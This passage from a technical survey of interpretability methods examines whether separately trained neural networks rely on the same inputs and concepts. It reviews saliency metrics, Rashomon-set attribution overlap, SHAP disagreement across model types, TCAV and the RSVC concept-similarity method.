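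The penalty for missing salient pixels varies widely between metrics. Bylinskii and colleagues took the true fixation map, set a random quarter of its salient pixels to zero, and expressed the drop in score as a percentage of the distance between a perfect score and chance. The drop was 15% for CC, 17% for AUC and 33% for SIM. It exceeded 100% for both information-theoretic metrics, meaning that the damaged map scored worse than a uniform one. The drop was only 2% for earth mover's distance, which measures how far the values of one map must move to produce the other, because nearby values can fill the holes by moving a short distance.

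Of the eight metrics, earth mover's distance is the only one that accounts for spatial distance. This would be useful for concept saliency maps, since IoU is 0 both for masks that narrowly miss each other and for masks at opposite ends of the picture. Earth mover's distance would distinguish a slight shift between two detectors' face regions from a real confusion of hair and neck. However, it is slow to calculate, and it would give a fairly good score to wheels and windows on a small, distant car.

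If a metric is sensitive to the blur or scale of a map, two models with the same knowledge can receive different scores. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) demonstrated this in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* by inventing a distribution of fixations, so that they knew the true distribution exactly. They used it to derive the best possible map for each of seven metrics, then tested all the maps on simulated fixations. No map did best on every metric. The best map for CC, for example, is a blurred version of the true distribution, because CC compares the map with blurred fixations.

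They solve this by having each model predict a probability distribution and deriving a separate map from it for each metric. In a test of six real models on 1,003 images, the metrics ranked the models differently when given the original maps, but in the same order when each metric received the map derived for it. The researchers had fitted the conversion for five of the models on the same images they used for the test, so the agreement might be less complete on new ones. Still, the result is strong evidence that much of the earlier disagreement came from the form of the maps.

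Maps made by different models for the same metric also looked more alike than maps made by one model for different metrics. Comparing maps by eye can therefore be misleading unless the analyst has prepared them all in the same way. The same is true of inspecting concept masks by eye.

Part of this solution also works for concept comparisons. An analyst can give both networks' maps the same grid size and sharpness before calculating an overlap score, and can try several thresholds to check whether the result holds. But Kümmerer and colleagues could derive the right map for each metric because all their metrics judge predictions of the same thing, the places where people look. The overlap score and the ranking score don't share a target in this way. Preparing the maps carefully would remove a disagreement caused by blur or scale, but the wheel map and the window map would still not overlap.

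## Do equally accurate networks attend to the same inputs?

Researchers have compared separately trained models far more often by their attributions than by their concepts. An attribution is a number that estimates how much one input, such as a pixel or a column in a table, contributed to a model's output. A pixel saliency map is a set of attributions laid out as an image. Comparing attributions requires no matching step, because both models receive the same inputs. Researchers must still choose whether to compare sets or rankings of inputs.

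### The Rashomon effect

Breiman named the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set formalizes this effect. For a tolerance ε, it contains every model of a given kind whose error is at most ε above the lowest error for that kind. If the best network is 87% accurate and ε is 0.01, the set contains every network that is at least 86% accurate. Nobody can list all possible networks, so researchers train a pool of them and keep those within ε of the best one. This empirical Rashomon set contains only networks that their training procedure reaches.

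Networks in the set may also differ in their predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* measures this by ambiguity, the share of test inputs for which at least two networks in the set predict different classes. For networks about 86% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, ambiguity reached about 50%. A typical pair disagrees much less, since an input is ambiguous even if only one of as many as 100 networks predicts a different class from the rest. Two networks that are each 86% accurate can disagree on at most 28% of the images, because at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree.

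It makes sense to compare two networks' attributions only for inputs on which both predict the same class, because otherwise the attributions may explain different predictions.

### Chest X-rays in 2020

In an early comparison of this kind, Arun, Gaw and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, 2020). They compared the saliency maps of two independently trained copies of the image classifier InceptionV3, and also compared InceptionV3's maps with those of DenseNet121, a CNN of a different design. They measured agreement between maps by Spearman correlation, which compares rank order. They used the Dice score (twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas) to check the maps against boxes drawn around the abnormality.

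The maps differed considerably even between the two copies of InceptionV3. Between the two architectures, Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps, and SmoothGrad, alone or combined with Integrated Gradients, gave the least similar.

Part of this contrast probably comes from the methods themselves. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a late layer's activation grid by how strongly it affects the class score, adds up the channels and enlarges the result, which gives a smooth, coarse map. SmoothGrad averages the derivative of the class score for every pixel over several noisy copies of the image, which gives a much grainier map. Suppose two networks' grainy maps share a signal, but each also contains independent noise with the same variance as the signal. Their Pearson correlation is 0.5. If the signal is constant within blocks of 64 pixels, averaging each map over those blocks raises the correlation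 to 0.98 without any change to the networks.

A coarse map could also agree with another for reasons unrelated to training, so Arun and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal. Maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, and XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, changed little. A map that barely changes when a network loses its training can't reveal much about how two trained networks differ. Yet the maps from SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients differed most between architectures, which suggests that much of the difference came from the architectures themselves and not from anything the networks had learned.

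A longer study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images. In its two sets of tests, SmoothGrad maps from retrained copies of InceptionV3 scored 0.18 and 0.27, the lowest of all methods, while XRAI maps scored highest, with 0.64 and 0.84. SmoothGrad therefore scores poorly even on a measure that doesn't compare rankings. XRAI's high scores are harder to interpret because it divides the image into regions before scoring them. Both networks receive the same image, so shared regions may account for some of the similarity.

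Neither result shows that equally accurate networks rely on different parts of an X-ray. Arun and colleagues did not match the networks for accuracy or limit the comparison to images that both networks classified the same way. More recent studies have controlled for these conditions better.

### Overlap among near-optimal networks

The 2026 experiments with Rashomon sets used pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, only in dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), or in all three. The networks were small fully connected ones for three tabular datasets, and ResNet-20, a CNN, for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

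For each pair of networks in a Rashomon set, and each example that both assigned to the same class, the researchers calculated the share of the top *k* inputs that the two attribution maps had in common. They set *k* to 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of all inputs and repeated the comparison with four attribution methods. Overlap was generally lowest between networks with different initial weights. It was higher between networks that differed only in data order or dropout, and this gap was wider for tables than for images. Because the researchers used different architectures for tables and images, they could not tell whether the type of data or the architecture made the gap wider.

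The overlap values changed with *k*, as they must. For two unrelated maps, the expected overlap is simply the share of inputs selected, so it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 between the smallest and largest *k*. One can correct for this by calculating

(overlap − *p*) / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share selected. An overlap of 0.40 at 10% and one of 0.50 at 25% both give 0.33, so they represent the same agreement beyond chance.

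The overlap expected by chance is 10% on both CIFAR-10 and tables, although the researchers suggest that accidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. On tables, the top 10% may contain only a handful of values, so the overlap varies more. One table has 21 columns, so its top 10% contains two of them and the overlap can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The order of the four sources of randomness was mostly the same for every value of *k*, and only sources with similar results changed places. The finding about initial weights is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the choice of *k*. It is less certain that a rank correlation would confirm it, because most of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image matter little to the prediction, and a correlation over all of them would largely reflect the order of the unimportant ones.

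Relaxing the accuracy requirement made almost no difference to attribution overlap on images. Larger Rashomon sets (sets of equally good networks) did not contain more varied networks. On tabular data, changing the initial weights gave the smallest sets in most settings, but those sets had the highest ambiguity and the lowest attribution overlap.

### Identical predictions by different kinds of model

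Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, asked whether the kind of model affects the explanation when the predictions are the same. The main experiment used 24 tabular datasets and five models. Four were built from decision trees, which predict by a series of yes-or-no splits, and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. For each test case on which all five models agreed, Thackshanaramana calculated SHAP attributions and compared every pair of models by Spearman correlation. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one.

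A second experiment included neural networks.

| Models compared | Mean Spearman correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |

The kind of model clearly affects agreement for trees and linear models, but it seems to matter much less for neural networks, which agree only slightly better with each other than with a different kind of model. Thackshanaramana attributes this to random differences in training and acknowledges that the result complicates the claim in the paper's title. The explanation fits the large effect of initial weights in the Rashomon experiments.

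The five models made identical predictions on the cases included, but they were not equivalent models. On average, all five agreed on 68.3% of the test cases. Even when they gave the same yes-or-no answer, their probabilities could differ. The linear model was also somewhat less accurate than the others (79.2%, against 81.8% to 82.7%).

Thackshanaramana regards a third experiment as the central evidence. On 20 datasets, two copies of the tree program XGBoost with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had one of 0.37. Thackshanaramana concludes that training randomness explains none of the gap. However, the study used default settings, under which XGBoost trains every tree on all rows and columns of the data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) note in *The Attribution Impossibility* that changing the seed then changes nothing, so the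 experiment most likely compared identical models. The correlation of 0.68 between different tree models is a better baseline, and it is still substantially higher than 0.37.

The paper also gives a proof that the gap persists with unlimited data if some inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. In a tree model, an input's SHAP attribution can depend on the other inputs, whereas in a linear model the attribution of input *j* is just its weight times its distance from the average, *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − mean of *x*ⱼ). This is a plausible reason for the disagreement, but the proof has a flaw. To show that tree models come to agree, it relies on SHAP depending only on which output a model gives for each input. A tree and a linear model that always gave the same output would therefore have the same attributions, so the gap has to come from differences in probabilities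 or from inputs on which the models disagree.

This study compared the order of features, but it also counted how often two models' top three features differed. They differed by at least one feature in 76.8% of comparisons, more than twice the 35.4% that fell below the correlation cut-off. Between tree and linear models, the rates were 87.6% for the top three and 55.6% for correlation, which implies roughly 70% and 22% for pairs of tree models. Tree models therefore seem to disagree with each other almost as often as with the linear model when judged by their top three features, but much less often when judged by correlation.

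In a worked example for one defendant in the COMPAS dataset, XGBoost gives prior convictions a share of 38% and age 24%, while logistic regression gives age 42% and prior convictions 29%. Both models have the same top two features, but in reverse order. The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.30 between the two explanations. Ranking the published shares, with missing features treated as zero, gives about 0.7, which would not count as a substantial disagreement under the paper's own cut-off.

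### Why correlated inputs have no dependable ranking

Some disagreement about attributions is unavoidable. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of inputs by importance can have all of the following properties for a set of models that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders:

- *Faithful*: if one input has a higher attribution than another in a model, the ranking for that model places it higher.
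- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model.
- *Complete*: the ranking places one input above the other in every pair, without ties.

Suppose one model gives a tumour's perimeter a higher attribution than its area, while another gives area the higher attribution. A complete ranking has to place one of them first, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. If perimeter comes first, the ranking isn't faithful to the second model.

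The proof does not mention correlation. Correlation matters because it makes such pairs of models likely. Let two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and compare these models:

Model A = 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

Model B = 0.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂

Their outputs differ by *x*₁ − *x*₂, with variance 2 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.04. This is only about 1% of the variance of either model's output, 3.97, so the models give nearly the same outputs. Yet *x*₁ is three times as important as *x*₂ in model A, and the reverse in model B. If training is equally likely to produce either ordering, two independently trained models will disagree about which input is more important half the time (2 × ½ × ½).

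Caraker and colleagues found almost exactly this in a dataset of breast tumours. Across 50 XGBoost models, the order of worst perimeter and worst area, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48%. Correlation alone does not make the order unstable. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one measurement was clearly more important.

The researchers also predict how lopsided the attributions become, but this prediction is much less secure. For boosted trees, their idealised formula gives a ratio of 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.95 gives 10.3. In their test, the corresponding ratio was 2.2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three splits deep. The impossibility proof does not use this formula.

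Giving up completeness by allowing ties can prevent flips, because tied inputs cannot change places. Caraker and colleagues average the attributions over many retrained models, so that interchangeable inputs have nearly equal values. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate fell from 45% with single models to 30% with averages over 25. They also report 0% for averages over 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so unless models were drawn more than once, there was only one such average to compare with itself. Such an average also doesn't help compare two particular networks, since it describes neither of them.

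The two-input example is more useful for that comparison. Models A and B rank the inputs differently, but they use almost the same information, and the inputs' combined contribution is almost the same in both. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually strongly correlated too, so two networks that both rely on a dog's ear could have quite different highest-ranked pixels within the ear. Adding up the attributions within small patches would remove this kind of disagreement, which is another reason to expect coarse Grad-CAM maps to agree better than SmoothGrad maps.

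Caraker and colleagues' argument that opposite rankings are inevitable does not extend to CNNs in general. It assumes that swapping two inputs in a model gives another model of the same kind, which is true of fully connected networks. In a CNN, the filters depend on which pixels are neighbours, so swapping two pixels generally gives a function that the CNN cannot reproduce. The impossibility proof still applies to any set of CNNs that rank two pixels in opposite orders, but one has to find such CNNs by experiment.

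This study compared the order of inputs one pair at a time, and other measures would show the same instability very differently. If worst perimeter and worst area are the two most important of the 30 measurements, swapping them changes which one ranks first but leaves the same two in the top two. The Spearman correlation over all 30 would fall only from 1 to 0.9996.

### Features that a student network does not share

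In knowledge distillation, a smaller or similar network (the student) learns partly from the outputs or internal features of an already trained one (the teacher). *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues, 2024) compares each student with a base model, which has the same architecture but was trained without a teacher, to see what the student learns that it would not have learned from the data alone.

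Their method, UniCAM, removes what the two networks share and maps what is left. At one layer of each network, it calculates the distances between all pairs of feature vectors and centres the resulting table around zero. If *S* is the student's table and *B* the base model's, the part unique to the student is

*S* − (⟨*S*, *B*⟩ / ⟨*B*, *B*⟩) *B*,

where ⟨*S*, *B*⟩ is the average product of matching entries. If the tables had only two entries, with *S* = (4, 2) and *B* = (1, 1), the factor would be 3 and the remainder (1, −1). UniCAM then makes a map of this remainder in much the same way as Grad-CAM. Exchanging the roles of the networks gives the features unique to the base model.

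In photographs of cats and dogs and of diseased leaves, the features unique to the student mostly lay on the animal or the affected part of the leaf, while those unique to the base model tended to lie in the background or on less relevant parts. The researchers also scored how closely each set of features related to the correct labels. The student's unique features scored higher in 21 of 24 comparisons on two datasets, but most of the scores were below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the relationships were very weak.

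Adhane and colleagues compared the student and base model using distance correlation, which is high if images that are far apart in one network's features are also far apart in the other's. By this score, the two networks were less alike in early and middle layers than in deep ones. An overlap score would probably also show a difference in the early layers, where the base model's Grad-CAM maps spread over the entire image while the student's concentrated on the object. The researchers did not rank images by a named concept, so it is unknown whether a ranking score would show a difference.

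The students were also more accurate than the base models, so this comparison doesn't show whether equally accurate networks rely on different features. Retraining alone can change what a network relies on, so some of the unique features may be unrelated to the teacher. Applying UniCAM to two base models with different initial weights would show how much difference to expect without distillation.

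### Is the disagreement in the models or in the method?

Two models' attributions can agree poorly because the models rely on different inputs, because the attribution method gives unsteady results, or because the method responds to something other than what the models have learned. Caraker and colleagues separated some of these causes on the breast tumour data. Its 30 measurements form 435 pairs, and they counted a pair as unstable if its flip rate was above 10%. Permutation importance, one of the methods in the table, shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

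| What changed between runs | Attribution method | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The neural network | KernelSHAP | 87% |
| Only the 50 background cases that KernelSHAP uses | KernelSHAP | 11% |
| Only the 200 background cases that KernelSHAP uses | KernelSHAP | 4% |
| The XGBoost model | TreeSHAP | 41% |
| The XGBoost model | Permutation importance | 91% |

Repeating KernelSHAP on a single neural network changed the order of few pairs, so random error in the method explains little of the 87%. Some of it may come from the data, because in most of these experiments each new seed also changed which cases went into the training and test sets. When Caraker and colleagues kept both sets fixed for XGBoost, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

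The choice of method matters a lot, since the share of unstable pairs more than doubles from TreeSHAP to permutation importance (last two rows of the table). The researchers conclude that correlated inputs cause the instability under both methods, because 97% of the pairs that were unstable under TreeSHAP were also unstable under permutation importance. That overlap is weak evidence, because 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' flip rates is better evidence of a common cause, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

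In Thackshanaramana's study, the gap between the two kinds of model also depended on the explanation method. With SHAP, agreement was 0.26 higher among tree models than between tree models and the linear model. With LIME, it was only 0.08 higher, although this figure comes from five datasets instead of 24. LIME approximates every model by a simple linear one near the case being explained, which makes different kinds of model look more alike. SHAP may exaggerate the difference, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the linear model, and these algorithms can treat correlated inputs differently. The study found little random error in either, but they could still differ systematically.

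Comparing overlaps measured with a single method seems more dependable than relying on the level of any one overlap. In the Rashomon experiments, all four attribution methods gave similar trends, with less overlap after a change of initial weights than after a change of data order or dropout. An analyst comparing two networks could therefore also retrain each one and use the same method to compare it with its retrained copy. If two copies of ResNet-50 have a top-10% overlap of 0.35, and ResNet-50 and another network have one of 0.33, there is little reason to think the architectures attend to different things. If the copies overlap at 0.80, the same 0.33 would indicate a real difference, as far as that method can detect one. To find out which of two conflicting methods is right about a network, researchers need images for which they know what the network used, as in an experiment by Kim and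 colleagues with captions written on photographs.

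## Does a shared concept mean that both networks use it?

Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with captions written on them. In one network's training set, every caption named the right object. In the other three sets, random words replaced some or all of the captions. The researchers tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relies on captions should lose accuracy. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but for cucumbers some relied on the picture and others on the caption.

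The overlap and ranking scores can't show whether both networks use a shared concept, because neither score measures what happens after the chosen layer. If an analyst copies a network and retrains only its last layer for a new task, the two networks match perfectly by both measures in all earlier layers, even if the last layer gives "wheel" a weight of 5 in the original and 0 in the copy. To find out whether both networks use a concept, the analyst has to measure its importance, which is how much it contributes to each network's output.

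### Two measures of concept importance

The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") measures the importance of a labelled concept for a class. For one image, let *a* be the activation at the chosen layer, *h* the class score that the rest of the network calculates from it, and *v* the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*,

where ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the class score changes with each number in *a*. *S* is therefore the rate at which the class score changes as the activation moves a tiny step in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

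A TCAV score of 0.5 means that the step raises the class score as often as it lowers it. Kim and colleagues therefore keep a concept only if a *t*-test over their repeated training runs shows that its average score differs from 0.5. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this check removed a misleading high score for "dotted" in zebras at one layer. "Striped" was the most important texture for zebras in all the results that passed.

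The score also depends on the layer. "Striped" influenced the zebra score from earlier layers, while the influence of a concept for race on the class "ping-pong ball" was stronger in layers closer to the output. The researchers published scores for GoogLeNet and a second classifier, Inception V3, but did not calculate how well the two networks agreed.

In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores matched the results of the tests without captions. For cabs, the picture had a high score in all four networks. For cucumbers, the picture's score rose with the share of wrong captions in the training set, and so did accuracy on photographs without captions. Pixel saliency maps were much less helpful. Fifty people used them to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in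 their right ones.

Because the TCAV score uses only the sign of *S*, a concept that adds a tiny amount to the class score in every image gets the highest possible value. Integrated gradients also measure the size of the effect. Kondapaneni and colleagues apply them to mined concepts, where each image has an amount *u* of every concept:

importance of concept *k* = *u*ₖ × (average of ∂*h*/∂*u*ₖ while all amounts grow evenly from 0 to their actual values)

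They approximate the average with 30 steps. For example, suppose the class score is the product of the amounts of two concepts, *u*₁ = 2 and *u*₂ = 3. The derivative with respect to *u*₁ is the current value of *u*₂, which grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the importance of the first concept is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The importance of the second concept is also 3, from 3 × 1. The two importances add up to the class score of 6.

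### Comparing two importance rankings

After matching the concepts of two networks, an analyst can rank each network's concepts by their importance values. The table shows an invented example for the class "bus". Each contribution is an integrated-gradients value averaged over photographs of buses.

| Concept | Contribution in A | Contribution in B | TCAV score in A | TCAV score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
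| Windows | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Wheels | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Road | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Lettering | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Sky | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | | |

The two networks give buses the same average score, and their TCAV scores rank the five concepts identically, for a Spearman correlation of 1. When the concepts are ranked by contribution instead, windows and road swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Network B gets 45% of its evidence for a bus from the road, compared with 15% for network A, and would probably do worse on buses parked on grass. The TCAV scores do not reflect this difference because, in both networks, more road raises the bus score in nearly every photograph.

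With only five concepts, a correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 21 have a correlation of at least 0.6 with a given order, so unrelated rankings would reach that level about 18% of the time. The contributions are more informative here than any single number calculated from them.

### Do importance estimates put concepts in the right order?

Two importance rankings can also differ because one of them is wrong. A concept-deletion test checks a ranking by removing concepts from the network's calculation one at a time, starting with the most important, and recording the class score after each removal. The better the ranking, the faster the score falls. Suppose the contributions in network B above are additive. Deleting concepts in order of contribution leaves scores of 5.5, 2, 1, 0.2 and 0. Deleting them in order of TCAV score leaves 9, 5.5,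 1, 0.2 and 0, so the TCAV ranking does worse.

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers in which each concept's contribution to a class score can be calculated exactly. At one layer, a sparse autoencoder rewrites every activation as a combination of a few concept vectors from a large dictionary, and the later layers receive only this rewritten version. Those layers are equivalent to multiplication by a matrix that depends on the input. Each class score is therefore a sum with one term per concept at each position, where each term is the amount of the concept times a weight. Adding the autoencoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points.

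Deletion tests on versions of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, using 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with eight images each, compared exact concept contributions with two common estimates. These were the gradient of the class score with respect to each concept and the Sobol index, which measures how much of the variation in the output a concept accounts for when concepts are masked at random. Deleting concepts in order of exact contribution made both the class score and overall accuracy fall faster than deleting them by either estimate, with the largest gap at earlier layers. Common estimates can therefore misrank important concepts, and two networks that use the same concepts could get different rankings.

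The Sobol indices may have done badly partly because they require so much computation. With 8,192 or more concepts per layer, the researchers could use only 4 sampling designs per image, and even these took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image. An earlier method with few concepts used 32 designs. The researchers did not test integrated gradients, so the result is a reason to run a deletion test on that measure, not evidence that it fails. The exact contributions are also available only for networks built in this special way.

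At early layers, accuracy collapsed after just a few concepts were deleted. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect that they represent an average activation that the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. When they repeated the test without deleting these concepts, the collapse disappeared, but the exact contributions still did best. Such concepts could mislead a comparison of two networks, because they would rank near the top in both and make the rankings look more alike, even though they don't help tell one image from another. Their amounts may also vary so little between images that any correlation between the networks is mostly noise.

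### RSVC: predicting one network's concepts from the other

Kondapaneni and colleagues combine similarity with importance in the method Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC). It works on one class at a time, such as "barbell".

The analyst collects the images that a network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong, and cuts each into 16 patches. The analyst then enlarges the patches to the normal input size, runs them through the network, reduces each activation to a single vector, and uses matrix factorisation to extract ten concepts. Vision transformers need a variant of the factorisation that allows negative numbers in the concept vectors. The analyst does the same for the other network, then pools the two sets of images and recalculates the amount of every concept in every patch. This gives each concept a series of amounts over the same patches.

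The next step is to predict each concept's amounts in network 1 from the activations of network 2. Let *A*₂ be the table of network 2's activations, with one row per patch, and *u* the list of amounts of one concept in network 1. The regression looks for weights *w* that minimise

(mean squared difference between *A*₂*w* and *u*) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights).

The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the prediction uses only a few of network 2's channels and is less likely to fit noise. The researchers set λ to 0.1. They fit five regressions on different portions of the training images, average the weights, and test the result on new images. The similarity score for the concept is the correlation between the predicted and actual amounts. Pearson and Spearman correlations were very similar in all their experiments, so they report only Pearson.

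Like the ranking score, RSVC correlates two series over the same images, but in RSVC the analyst fits one series to the other. A high score therefore means only that network 2 contains the information needed to reconstruct the concept. Network 2 may have no single concept like it. The score also depends on which network is used to predict the other, since network 2 may predict network 1's concepts better than network 1 predicts network 2's.

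For comparison, the researchers also predict each network's concepts from its own activations. These scores are much higher than those between networks, but they are not perfect because the ten concepts reproduce the activations only approximately. A score of 0.6 between networks is therefore weak evidence of a difference if the same concept scores only 0.65 when predicted from its own network's activations.

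### When one network splits a concept in two

Kondapaneni and colleagues also describe a quicker measure without regression. It correlates a concept's amounts with those of every mined concept in the other network and keeps the highest correlation. This can miss shared information. In their example, one network has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while the other has a separate concept for each. Four invented patches show the effect:

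| Patch | Network 1: ears and snout | Network 2: ears | Network 2: snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined concept has a correlation of 0.71 with each of "ears" and "snout", so the quicker measure gives 0.71. A regression can add the two and reach 1 (slightly less with the penalty on large weights, if there is noise). If network 2 split the concept into three equal and independent parts, the highest correlation would be 0.58.

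The quicker measure can also miss a concept that is present in the other network's activations, because the concept may not be among the ten that the factorisation found. The researchers therefore treat the measure as a noisy lower bound. In the second-to-last layers of all four pairs of networks they studied, regression gave most concepts a higher score than the quicker measure did.

They used the quicker measure to compare whole networks layer by layer. Similarity was highest in early layers and declined with depth, then rose slightly near the output. Between networks of the same family, layers at the same relative depth tended to match, as Mikriukov and colleagues found for SSD and YOLOv5s. This pattern did not hold between families. For example, roughly the first half of ResNet-50 was most similar to the first third of ViT-S.

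### Similarity and importance in four pairs of networks

The researchers chose two pairs with a clear difference in accuracy and two without. DINO and MAE are vision transformers with the same design but different pretraining. The researchers trained both further on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs.

| Pair | Accuracy | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6% and 79.8% | ImageNet |
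| ViT-S and ViT-L | 81.3% and 85.8% | ImageNet |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | 79.8% and 81.3% | ImageNet |
| DINO and MAE | 71.2% each | NABirds |

In all four pairs, most concepts had a similarity above about 0.6. For DINO and MAE, the average was 0.80 in both directions, and it stayed at 0.80 when the researchers repeated the training on birds with a different random seed. Two copies of DINO that differed only in this seed averaged 0.89, so more than half of the gap between 0.80 and a perfect score appears even when the pretraining is the same.

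The researchers then plotted each concept's similarity against its importance, measured with integrated gradients. Many of the least similar concepts in the ResNets had little importance. But in every pair except DINO and MAE, some concepts of medium or high importance had low or medium similarity. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that concepts with medium similarity and medium importance account for most of the differences in behaviour, and that a few networks also have important concepts that the other network lacks.

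ResNet-50 and ViT-S have nearly the same accuracy, but each has a concept that the other does not fully reproduce. For "barbell", ResNet-50 has an important concept that responds to hands lifting a bar. The prediction of this concept from ViT-S was too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people around gym equipment. For "strawberry", ViT-S has a concept for mixed fruit that includes strawberries, and ResNet-50 could not reproduce it at all.

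Two networks can agree on the top of a ranking and on little else, so the researchers show the patches where the prediction error is largest. The regression makes such partial agreement more likely because it squares the errors, which gives the largest amounts the most influence on the fit.

The number of unmatched concepts depends on the settings. Mining 20 concepts per class instead of 10 added a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones, and a higher λ lowered similarity in general. A statement such as "30% of the concepts are unique to this network" would therefore mean little without the settings.

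These plots also show a concept's importance only in the network it came from. If a concept is important in network 1 and network 2 predicts it with a correlation of 0.95, network 2 might still not use it. An analyst could test this by treating the regression weights *w* as a concept vector in network 2's layer and calculating how sensitive network 2's class scores are to it.

In one experiment, however, a feature that a network did not use was also absent from its last layer. The researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs, some of which had a small pink square pasted onto them. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. For the second, it appeared on half of all pictures regardless of species, so it was useless as a clue. Both networks were about 34% accurate. The first network developed a concept for the square,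 which had close to zero similarity to anything in the second network. Two other eider concepts matched well. But the second network's training favored discarding the square, and a concept that is useless for one class but useful for another would probably remain in the layer.

### The replacement test

A low correlation may come from patches that do not matter to the network's decisions. To check whether it has any effect on the output, Kondapaneni and colleagues replace the concept's actual amounts with the predicted ones:

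1. Take the table of concept amounts in network 1 and replace the column for one concept with the amounts predicted from network 2.
2. Multiply the table by the concept vectors to rebuild network 1's activations.
3. Run the rebuilt activations through the rest of network 1.
4. Repeat the procedure with amounts predicted from network 1's own activations, and compare the two results.

The last step is needed because any prediction introduces some error, and only the additional error is evidence about network 2. The researchers measure the change using the distance between the rebuilt activations, the KL divergence between the two sets of class scores (0 if they give the same probabilities), and how often the predicted class stays the same.

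Suppose network 1 multiplies the amount of a concept by 3 to get the concept's contribution to a class score. If the amount predicted from network 2 is too low by 2, the class score falls by 6. If network 1 multiplies the amount by 0 instead, the same error changes the activations but not the score.

The lower a concept's similarity, the more the rebuilt activations changed. The class scores changed with similarity only for sufficiently important concepts, and replacing unimportant ones had no visible effect. Whether the predicted class changed depended on both similarity and importance. These trends were roughly the same in all four network pairs. For DINO and MAE, smaller drops in similarity produced changes of the same order as in the other pairs, but the researchers could not tell whether the pretraining or the bird photographs caused this.

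The test is good evidence that the similarity scores reflect differences that matter to network 1. It provides no evidence about network 2's decisions, because only network 1's final layers process the rebuilt activations. Running the test in both directions checks whether the scores matter to each network for its own concepts, but it still does not show whether network 2 uses a concept from network 1 that it can predict well.

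Networks with highly similar concepts may also perform differently. In another experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 without the 169 classes of waterbirds, then retrained only its last layer on all classes. It was 25% accurate, compared with 34% for the network trained on everything. Yet its concepts were only slightly more dissimilar than those of a copy trained with a different seed.

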